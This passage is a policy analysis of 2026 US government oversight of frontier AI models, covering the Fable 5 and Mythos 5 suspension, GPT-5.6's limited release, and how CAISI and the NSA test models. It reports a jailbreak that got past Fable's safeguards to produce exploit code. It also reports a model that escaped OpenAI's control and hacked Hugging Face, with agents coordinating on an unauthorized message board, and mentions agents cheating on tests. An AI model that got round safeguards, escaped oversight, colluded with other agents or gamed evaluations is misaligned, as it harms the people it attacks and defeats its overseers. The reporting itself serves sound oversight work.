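In June the Commerce Department had already shown that the government could stop a model without using the order. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive work. In the preceding weeks the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

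Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower trick that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The finding reached senior officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after launch.

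Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 in the recall, Defense One reported. The NSA's director sets the cyber threshold, but the agency could not protect its own use of the model from another department's decision.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can send privately to tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* sets out the two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

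Both grounds are open to dispute. The military intelligence rule concerns a limited set of countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered foreigners of every nationality. More fundamentally, using a model over the internet may not be an export at all, since the user receives only the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department might reply that a foreign rival can train its own model on the answers, but this argument seems weak because the rules exempt finished programs from one of the relevant controls, even though engineers can sometimes work back from a program to its source code. A company had challenged the directive in court by 23 June.

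The facts were also in dispute. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later tested the Amazon technique on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its account of the affair, reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, attackers could get from other models anything they lost when Fable was withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

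Officials may have had another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic replied that the government had never raised the matter.

### How access came back

Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks working on a fix. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that it stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless programming work. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the government, because if the old safeguards were already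 that strong, it's hard to see why the model had to come down.

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a license, but kept the restriction on Fable. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Mythos 5 returned for some US organizations, while Anthropic and the government continued to discuss access for others.

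Technical work was only part of the reason. Chris Fall, who then led CAISI, met with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the shutdown. But Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles, the president's chief of staff, pressed Commerce to work with the company on reopening access. Their pressure and CAISI's tests both supported reopening, so the outcome doesn't show which mattered more.

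Anthropic argued on 12 June that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Executive Order 14409 provides no such process because it disclaims any power to block releases.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This time there was no legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed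 the model with Lutnick on 24 June, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI agreed, though Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". The limited release began on 26 June. The administration was to approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

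Fortune (2026) reported that Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6, did not cross the "Cyber Critical" threshold, the highest level of danger in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an exploit but never produced a working one. The government agencies had until August to set their own threshold and had not yet done so. So the officials who judged GPT-5.6 to be "Mythos-like" had no fixed standard and were comparing it with another product.

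CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, after 13 days of limited access.

The White House rejected this description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios for *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The order does not require permission, but a week earlier Commerce Secretary Lutnick had written on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recorded. His wording is harder to reconcile with the official's statement. OpenAI could legally have refused the request,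 but refusing would have been a considerable risk because Commerce had just forced a competitor's models off the market.

### What the test results changed

Another company's report, rather than test results, prompted the action against Fable. The government had taken part in testing Fable's safeguards before launch. Test results may have mattered more at the end of each episode, when the government relaxed its position after CAISI's tests. But officials never published a standard that either model had to meet, so outsiders can't tell what result would have kept GPT-5.6 in limited release.

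The benchmark the order requires would not have settled the argument over Fable either. It measures cyber capability, but the disagreement was about how serious it was that someone had got past the safeguards of a model everyone agreed was highly capable. Anthropic noted that the industry has no common scale for this and has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker must add, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Writing such a scale is ordinary work for a standards body, so NIST could have helped in June without any power over releases.

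Which agency did the testing probably made little difference to these two decisions. If the NSA rather than CAISI had tested Fable, the findings would have gone to the same cabinet secretaries and White House staff, who would have been just as free to disregard them. An NSA report might have impressed officials who were worried about China, but there is no evidence either way. The choice of agency matters more for the label, because the NSA director helps build the test and decides what score is high enough.

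Developers, by contrast, can act on their own results immediately. In September OpenAI decided not to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after concluding that it failed the company's safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. OpenAI did not need a label or a license to withhold the model.

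## Which body has the knowledge and staff to test models

The case for letting the NSA director set the cyber threshold is that people who know a lot about attacks are the best judges of a model that can carry them out. The wider argument for putting security agencies in charge of testing goes like this:

1. The gravest dangers from frontier models are security dangers, such as cyberattacks and weapons.
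2. Judging these dangers takes secret knowledge of attacks and weapons.
3. Only security agencies have that knowledge.
4. So security agencies should lead the testing.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an agency can share its knowledge with a testing body that someone else runs. Security agencies also don't all hold the same secrets. The NSA's hackers, for example, have no special knowledge of viruses that infect people, so the question of who should test models needs a separate answer for each danger.

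### Cyberattack

The argument for security agencies is strongest on knowledge and staff. The NSA has one of the government's deepest pools of cyber talent, according to Horizon. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, has revived Tailored Access Operations, an elite unit that goes after the hardest targets abroad, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Washington Post story in Spanish.

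Security agency staff may know things that no public test can measure. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a common office router. A civilian tester can confirm that the flaw is real and the model's attack works. The NSA might also know that a foreign intelligence service has been using the same flaw for a year, so the model would add little to that service's power. Or it might know that the router sits in a sensitive network, which would make the flaw much more serious. This knowledge matters most for setting a threshold, since the right level depends on what attackers can already do.

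Representative Jim Himes made this case when he called for the NSA to have early access, describing the agency as "where our real computational brains are". Defense One reported that he also wanted Commerce involved because "across the government, we should be looking at these capabilities". In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" in a letter asking the White House to let the agency and CAISI work together.

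Much hacking skill isn't secret, though. Security companies and universities have plenty of it, and CAISI also tests models' hacking abilities. Testers also need to know how to get a model to do its best, which hackers don't necessarily know. A model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and instructions, so testers have to try many setups. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants more money for CAISI, they also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's recorded reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

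The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that AI changes so fast that people at the technological frontier usually have the most current expertise, and most of them work outside government. This makes finding staff to test models as much a problem for the NSA as for NIST.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was mediocre at hacking but gave dangerous help with a biological weapon would not reach the threshold. The unpublished framework may be broader, since people briefed on it said that it refers to national security risks in general, but the order doesn't call for a test of whether models help with weapons. CAISI's remit is wider, since its 2025 mandate named biosecurity and the misuse of chemicals alongside cybersecurity, according to Investing News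 Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

To judge a model's answer about nuclear weapon design, a tester has to know the right answer, which the government keeps secret. But the people who know these secrets work mainly at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) rather than at the NSA. The department's supercomputers were also the first to host frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies could test models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but the executive order gives the Energy Department no task.

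Whether these laboratories count as "security agencies" depends partly on how the term is defined. They design nuclear weapons, but they belong to a civilian department and scientists run them. If they count, the argument for security agencies holds for nuclear weapons, but it is not a reason to choose the NSA.

Biological knowledge is more scattered. Scientists publish most of their biology openly, and much of the difficulty in using it comes from the laboratory skill required. A tester therefore needs working biologists who can judge whether a model's advice would get a beginner past the points where beginners fail. Some useful knowledge is secret, such as what spies have learned about foreign weapons programs, and anyone setting a threshold should want it, but it is a small part of what a tester needs. The National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency, belongs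 to the taskforce that CAISI leads on national security testing. CAISI also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to build its weapons tests with the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, expects AI in biology to have a "Mythos moment" soon, although Horizon notes that many people are skeptical. If Ball is right, the government's most formal testing process will be measuring the wrong danger.

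### Models that act against their operators' wishes

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of a model, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the bill to write CAISI into law, told a hearing the next day that the attack showed how urgent the center's work is, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

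An NSA hacker could probably judge how skillful the attack on Hugging Face was. But a tester wants to know beforehand whether a model is likely to carry out such an attack, and secrets about foreign spies help little with that. Companies, universities and nonprofits do most of the research on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They publish much of this research.

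CAISI can reasonably claim to have the knowledge and staff to test models. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, according to Transformer. It has also published research on how AI agents cheat on standardized tests to score higher, according to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March. In another experiment, CAISI built a copy of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether an attacker could hijack an agent working there. This experiment concerns security more than misalignment, because a hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions, but tests for either problem need a realistic work environment for the agent.

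The NSA can help after an agent gets loose, because containing one is much like containing an intruder. This is presumably one reason it joined CAISI and CISA in writing the October guidance on control incidents. The NSA says its AI center protects systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which could include misalignment, but the threats it then lists are attacks, thefts and damage.

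Nobody has mastered this kind of testing. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process even for an agent that books flights. Kapoor said older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent can make a huge mistake along the way and still book the right one, so a tester has to examine every step. Working out how to do that reliably is a measurement problem that secret intelligence won't solve.

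### Everyday harms to users

Calling security dangers the gravest is a judgment about priorities, and it leaves out harms such as a lending model that rejects applicants because of their race or a chatbot that reveals a customer's private records. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Testing for these harms requires knowledge of the law and the people affected, and intelligence agencies have no particular advantage in either.

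NIST is better placed to address harms such as bias and discrimination, but it has been pulling back from that work. Its Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from CAISI, runs a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI to help organizations evaluate their own systems. But *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes how a working group on society and technology, proposed at a 2023 NIST workshop, became a group on safety and security. Oduro attended the workshop and had asked every group to take up these concerns. In Oduro's view, CAISI's 2025 mandate moved the center further from them. Putting CAISI in charge instead of the NSA would therefore do little about these harms unless CAISI's mandate also changed.

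### The case for CAISI

CAISI's supporters make their own argument from expertise. They point to its skill in measurement, its AI specialists and its good relations with developers.

A threshold is useful only if the test scores compared with it are reliable, and NIST's main work is making measurements reliable. In early 2026 its AI work included a draft guide to automated evaluations, a publication on the statistics of test results and another on monitoring models after release. Transformer reported that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

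CAISI's relations with developers also help it test models. Its agreements give it access to models and waive the developer's terms of service, according to NIST. Those terms normally forbid users to attack a model's safeguards, which testers have to do. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. OpenAI's praise is useful evidence, but a developer may also prefer a tester that cannot delay its products. CAISI isn't the only agency with access to models, since the NSA has tested Mythos too.

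CAISI can also draw on other agencies' secret knowledge. It leads a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, which brings together experts from several departments (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). In March 2026 its members included the NSA, CISA, the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health. These experts can join CAISI's tests under its May agreements with developers, according to Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). CAISI, a civilian body, can therefore use the NSA's expertise in hacking and the Energy Department's in nuclear weapons without handing over the testing to either.

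It is hard to tell how well this works in practice, because NIST's slides list the taskforce's members and goals but none of its findings.

### What a CAISI evaluation looks like

The fullest public example of the center's recent work is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, about a month before the White House halted such reports. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a Chinese model with openly available weights. DeepSeek reported that it performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI set out to measure how far the model actually trailed the best American models.

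CAISI compared DeepSeek's model with three American ones on nine benchmarks in five fields. To test hacking, it used 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges from a training platform developed by Arizona State University. In these challenges, the player has to break into a practice system to find hidden text. CAISI also built a private test, PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved, except in the last row.

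| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimate) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
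| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined score | All five | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The combined score comes from a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

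pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek's model therefore multiplies the odds by about 12. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving some task, GPT-5.5 would solve it more than nine times out of ten.

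CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model performed about as well as the eight-month-old GPT-5, rather than the two-month-old models in DeepSeek's comparison. It also found that the model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's model carefully. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look bad. It gave the models the same scaffolding and comparable budgets. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the GPQA-Diamond benchmark to check that it had set the model up properly.

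The estimate of an eight-month lag is uncertain, however, because it depends on which tests were used. DeepSeek's model matched or beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond. It fell well behind on only three benchmarks (hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning). PortBench and the abstract reasoning test use questions that are not public, which suggests that the model may have seen material like the public questions in other tests during training. It may also just be worse at long tasks.

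The hacking score is the least reliable number in the table for setting a cyber threshold. CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges on DeepSeek's model and estimated the rest with its statistical method. Capture-the-flag exercises also have known solutions and lack the defenders who would notice and respond to an attack on a real network. The NSA could help make the test more realistic in this respect. CAISI did not need its relations with developers to test DeepSeek's model, because anyone can download it.

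### Money and staff

Sources put CAISI's yearly funding at either $10 million or $15 million because some count a loan. Congress gave the center $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. The loan added about $5 million a year, which gives the $15 million that Transformer and the Institute for Progress report. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so the higher figure no longer holds unless the center has found new funding.

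The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI would need up to $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the 2025 AI Action Plan. That includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million for running evaluations and following the field, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and foreign bodies, and $3.5 million for bringing AI experts into government. The remaining $32 million or so would cover support staff, contractors, computing and other overheads. A minimal version of the center, able to do little beyond basic evaluations, would cost $26 million. The institute based these rough estimates on conversations with testing organizations and on staffing at similar bodies.

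CAISI's exact headcount isn't public, but the institute puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, even if the center spent nothing on computing. Britain's institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer.

The administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to budget slides from NIST (2026), or to $27 million by the institute's count. Obernolte's bill provides $20 million a year, although he thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million.

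More money would not solve every staffing problem. Kratsios told the July hearing that it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted talented people to come for limited "tours of duty". Political interference makes the job even less attractive. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director. The Associated Press reported that the head of NIST has been filling in since Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned.

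The NSA is far larger, with more than 30,000 military and civilian employees by Infobae's account. But it is hard to tell from that total how many of them can test a frontier model, and the agency's public page for its AI Security Center gives neither a staff figure nor a budget. The NSA set up the center after an internal study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major security problem, according to Insurance Journal (2023). General Nakasone said at the time that the center would also contribute to evaluation methods. The center's public output includes joint guidance on protecting the data behind AI systems, which the NSA announced in May 2025.

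The center has many other duties. It supplies most of the technical expertise for a task force on using commercial models on the most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. In a June memorandum, the president also told it to help companies protect their technology, such as by staging mock attacks and helping to vet employees. If the same specialists do all of this work, they may have little time to test new models.

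Rudd is reorganizing the NSA into five mission centers, one of them for AI. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that nobody yet knew what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI unit. The agency also seems short of experienced people. A former official told the Washington Post that it was "begging" staff who had left, especially leaders, to come back.

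CISA is in worse shape. According to Horizon, it had lost about a third of its staff in the year to June 2026 and was on its third acting director. The Institute for Progress reported that CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after the model appeared. Yet the executive order gives CISA a share in building the classified benchmark. CISA should know better than the NSA or NIST how quickly hospitals and utilities can repair their systems, which matters a great deal in judging the danger of a new hacking model. With so few staff, it may struggle to use that knowledge in the tests.

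The government could also use testers from outside these agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already work on AI and cybersecurity under defense contracts, and they have the secure buildings and technical staff that classified testing requires. The June memorandum also directs the government's personnel office to create a reserve of already vetted outside AI experts whom agencies can call on.

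## What secret tests protect and what they cost

A test that draws on the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers has to be partly secret, because anyone who studied it could work out some of what the agency knows. Executive Order 14409 goes further and calls for the whole process to be classified. But testers can separately hide the questions, the method, the threshold, the result for a particular model, or the fact that they tested it, and a good reason for hiding one may not justify hiding another.

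### Five things a tester can hide

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions, because a model can memorize published answers. Some questions are also dangerous to publish. A task built around an unrepaired flaw in hospital software, for example, would reveal that flaw to anyone who read it. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from pointing out bad questions, such as those with wrong answers or tasks that bear little resemblance to a real attack. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing a few samples and by releasing old questions once software makers have repaired the flaws they rely on.

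The method is the rest of the procedure: how many tasks there are, how long the model works on each, what tools and how many attempts it gets, and how the testers turn the results into a score. Publishing it carries some risk. A setup that helps a tester get the best hacking out of a model will do the same for a criminal, and a test of whether a model can evade a particular monitoring system reveals that the government relies on that system. These risks justify withholding certain details, but not the number of tasks.

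Outsiders who can't see a test's method can't repeat the test or find mistakes in it, and mistakes are likely in such a young field. CAISI acknowledged that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge" when it asked for comments on its draft guide to automated testing, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

A developer that knows the threshold can aim just below it, which is a problem if the model only looks weaker during the test. If the company actually makes the model worse at hacking, the government has got what it wanted. Revealing a threshold based on what foreign hackers can already do would also give them a hint of how much the NSA knows about them. But if the threshold is secret, a developer can't plan around it or argue that the agency put its model on the wrong side, and competitors can't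 check that the same threshold applies to everyone. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush administration, made a similar complaint in the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), saying that nobody has a good understanding of what will land a model in the penalty box.

A published result can help attackers choose a model, but it also warns the people they might attack. In September 2025 CAISI reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Senator Budd (2026) praised this work for helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. Testers can often give such a warning without the details an attacker would need. If the model is unreleased, they can wait to publish the warning until its release.

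Finally, a company may not want anyone to know that a test took place. The news could reveal an unannounced product, or a close relationship with a spy agency that might put off foreign customers. The first reason disappears when the model comes out. Secrecy about a test's existence is also the most damaging kind, because people who don't know about a test can't ask about its method or result, and customers can't tell whether a model passed a test or never took one. Courts cannot review an action they cannot identify, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the nonprofit's lawsuit over the government's unpublished framework for early access to models.

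### A benchmark with 50 tasks

An invented example illustrates what is at stake in the method. Suppose that the cyber benchmark has 50 tasks and that a model gets the label if it solves at least 60 percent of them, which is 30 tasks. The testers run a model whose true success rate is 58 percent, meaning that it would solve 58 percent of a very large number of similar tasks. It belongs below the line. But 50 tasks are a small sample, and the chance that the model solves 30 or more is

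P(X ≥ 30) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.58ᵏ × 0.42⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.45, adding up the terms from k = 30 to k = 50.

Luck alone would therefore earn the model the label in about 45 percent of runs. It solves 29 tasks on average, but the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.58 × 0.42), or about 3.5 tasks, so its score usually falls somewhere between 22 and 36. Two laboratories that each ran the test once would disagree about the label roughly half the time. The opposite mistake is common too, since a model with a true rate of 62 percent would miss the label in about a third of runs. With 1,000 tasks instead of 50, the first model's chance of a wrong label would fall from 45 percent to about 11 percent. (These figures treat the tasks as equally hard and unrelated to one another, which real tasks never quite are.)

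Now suppose the agency publishes its method and threshold but keeps the questions secret. The developer can still do the same arithmetic. If its model scored 31, it can ask for a second run or a longer test. An outside scientist can object that 31 and 45 shouldn't count as the same finding.

The method would also show how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds on about 26 percent of its attempts will score 60 percent on average if it gets three tries at each task and needs only one success. Anyone comparing that score with a company's single-attempt score would badly misjudge the model.

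The developer could also write its own questions of the same kind, follow the published procedure and compare scores. A large gap might mean the government's testers had set the model up badly. CAISI checked for this kind of error by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on a public benchmark.

Neither the developer nor the scientist could discover a wrong answer in the marking key, or tasks that have little to do with real break-ins. Someone with a clearance would have to look for those errors. If the agency also kept the threshold secret, a developer with a score of 31 wouldn't know that its result was close enough to dispute. The NSA may well run long tests, repeat them and allow for chance, but outsiders can't know whether it does.

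### Objections to the classified benchmark

Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organization, accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. But in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that it also keeps smaller companies, academics and journalists from knowing what the threshold is, how officials chose it or how consistently they apply it. Many security professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure won't know either, although they are among the people the order is meant to help.

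Hickok compares the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and keeps records that courts or independent experts can eventually review. The comparison is only partly fair, because publishing a set of hacking tasks could help criminals in a way that publishing a crash test doesn't. Those regulators can also keep a product off the market, while the NSA director's label imposes no legal duty. But the comparison works for the threshold and much of the method. Drug companies know roughly what evidence they have to produce, and knowing it doesn't make their drugs less safe.

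Hickok also argues that the order lets an intelligence agency help decide which outside organizations get privileged access to the best models. The government's later court papers suggest that the White House held more of this power, because companies had sent their customer lists to the National Cyber Director's office. In either case, the public couldn't see the criteria for choosing who got early access. Hickok would have preferred an order creating a robust, public evaluation standard. She expects that very few foreign governments would trust a certificate from the NSA.

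Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made a similar distinction, telling the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". According to the Daily Signal, officials justified the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework was still changing. The second reason is weak, because NIST regularly publishes unfinished documents and marks them as drafts. The White House also argued, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, that some aspects of the evaluations legitimately need to stay secret. That is true of the questions, but it doesn't explain why a company can't read the rules of a program it might want to join.

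This kind of secrecy also favors the companies that officials invite to briefings. Fortune reported that after the August meeting, much of the industry knew as little as the public did. A small developer that wasn't invited has to guess what its larger competitors were told.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what outsiders can do when they have the details. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis. The two groups reviewed about 1,300 agent transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board, with some 700 joining the attack. Protect Democracy points out that researchers now working on this failure can't tell whether the government's framework tests for it. They might be duplicating the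 government's work, or leaving a gap that each side assumes the other has filled.

### How CAISI stopped publishing its results

CAISI published results as well as methods until June 2026. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out the order. The center could still test models and share the results inside the government. According to the same story, carried by Hindustan Times, White House officials had earlier told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

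Nobody in the administration gave a detailed public reason. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal only that many agencies were working closely together on the president's AI agenda. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* linked the halt to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern would justify withholding particular findings, but it is a poor reason to stop every assessment, including comparisons like that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, where most scores were for mathematics, science and ordinary programming.

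According to the Journal's sources, some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluation, and some resented him for it. They thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A presidential memorandum on AI and national security, published the same week as the order, named security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats.

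OpenAI sided with CAISI. It had talked to officials about preserving the center's power, and a week before the story appeared it had published a policy proposal to make the center the government's leading evaluator of frontier models. According to a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the proposal would also have CAISI measure "recursive self-improvement", the ability of AI systems to build better AI systems. OpenAI was defending CAISI's standing and resources more than the center's right to publish. Hickok, by contrast, wrote that the White House was censoring the work of civilian bodies whose missions are public.

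Budd made the fullest case for publication in his letter of 26 June. He argued that publishing findings helps later researchers and "nurtures the entire research ecosystem" of companies and private testers that evaluate models. CAISI had also shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. Budd asked that CAISI work with the NSA and that the administration let CAISI publish its research as far as possible.

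The halt was supposed to last while the administration carried out the order. The deadline for the benchmark and the framework passed on 1 August, and that month members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research and that the White House had not answered specific questions about the center. Some critics feared that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry.

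On 24 November, CAISI released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the draft on measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities. Outsiders can therefore still read and criticize some of the center's methods, but they can't see how any new model performed.

This makes it hard to judge CAISI itself. Transformer noticed that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. Transformer took this as a sign that the British testers were more skilled. They may be, but CAISI could also have found weaknesses and reported them only in private.

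### What freedom-of-information law would release

The Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions, four of which matter most here. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from outside sources. Exemption 5 covers certain privileged material, such as legal advice and discussions that lead up to a decision.

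The NSA could withhold the benchmark's questions, threshold and results under Exemption 1. It also has an unusually strong claim under Exemption 3, because the National Security Agency Act of 1959 allows it to withhold information about its activities even when it is unclassified. The agency could therefore refuse to release an unclassified description of its method.

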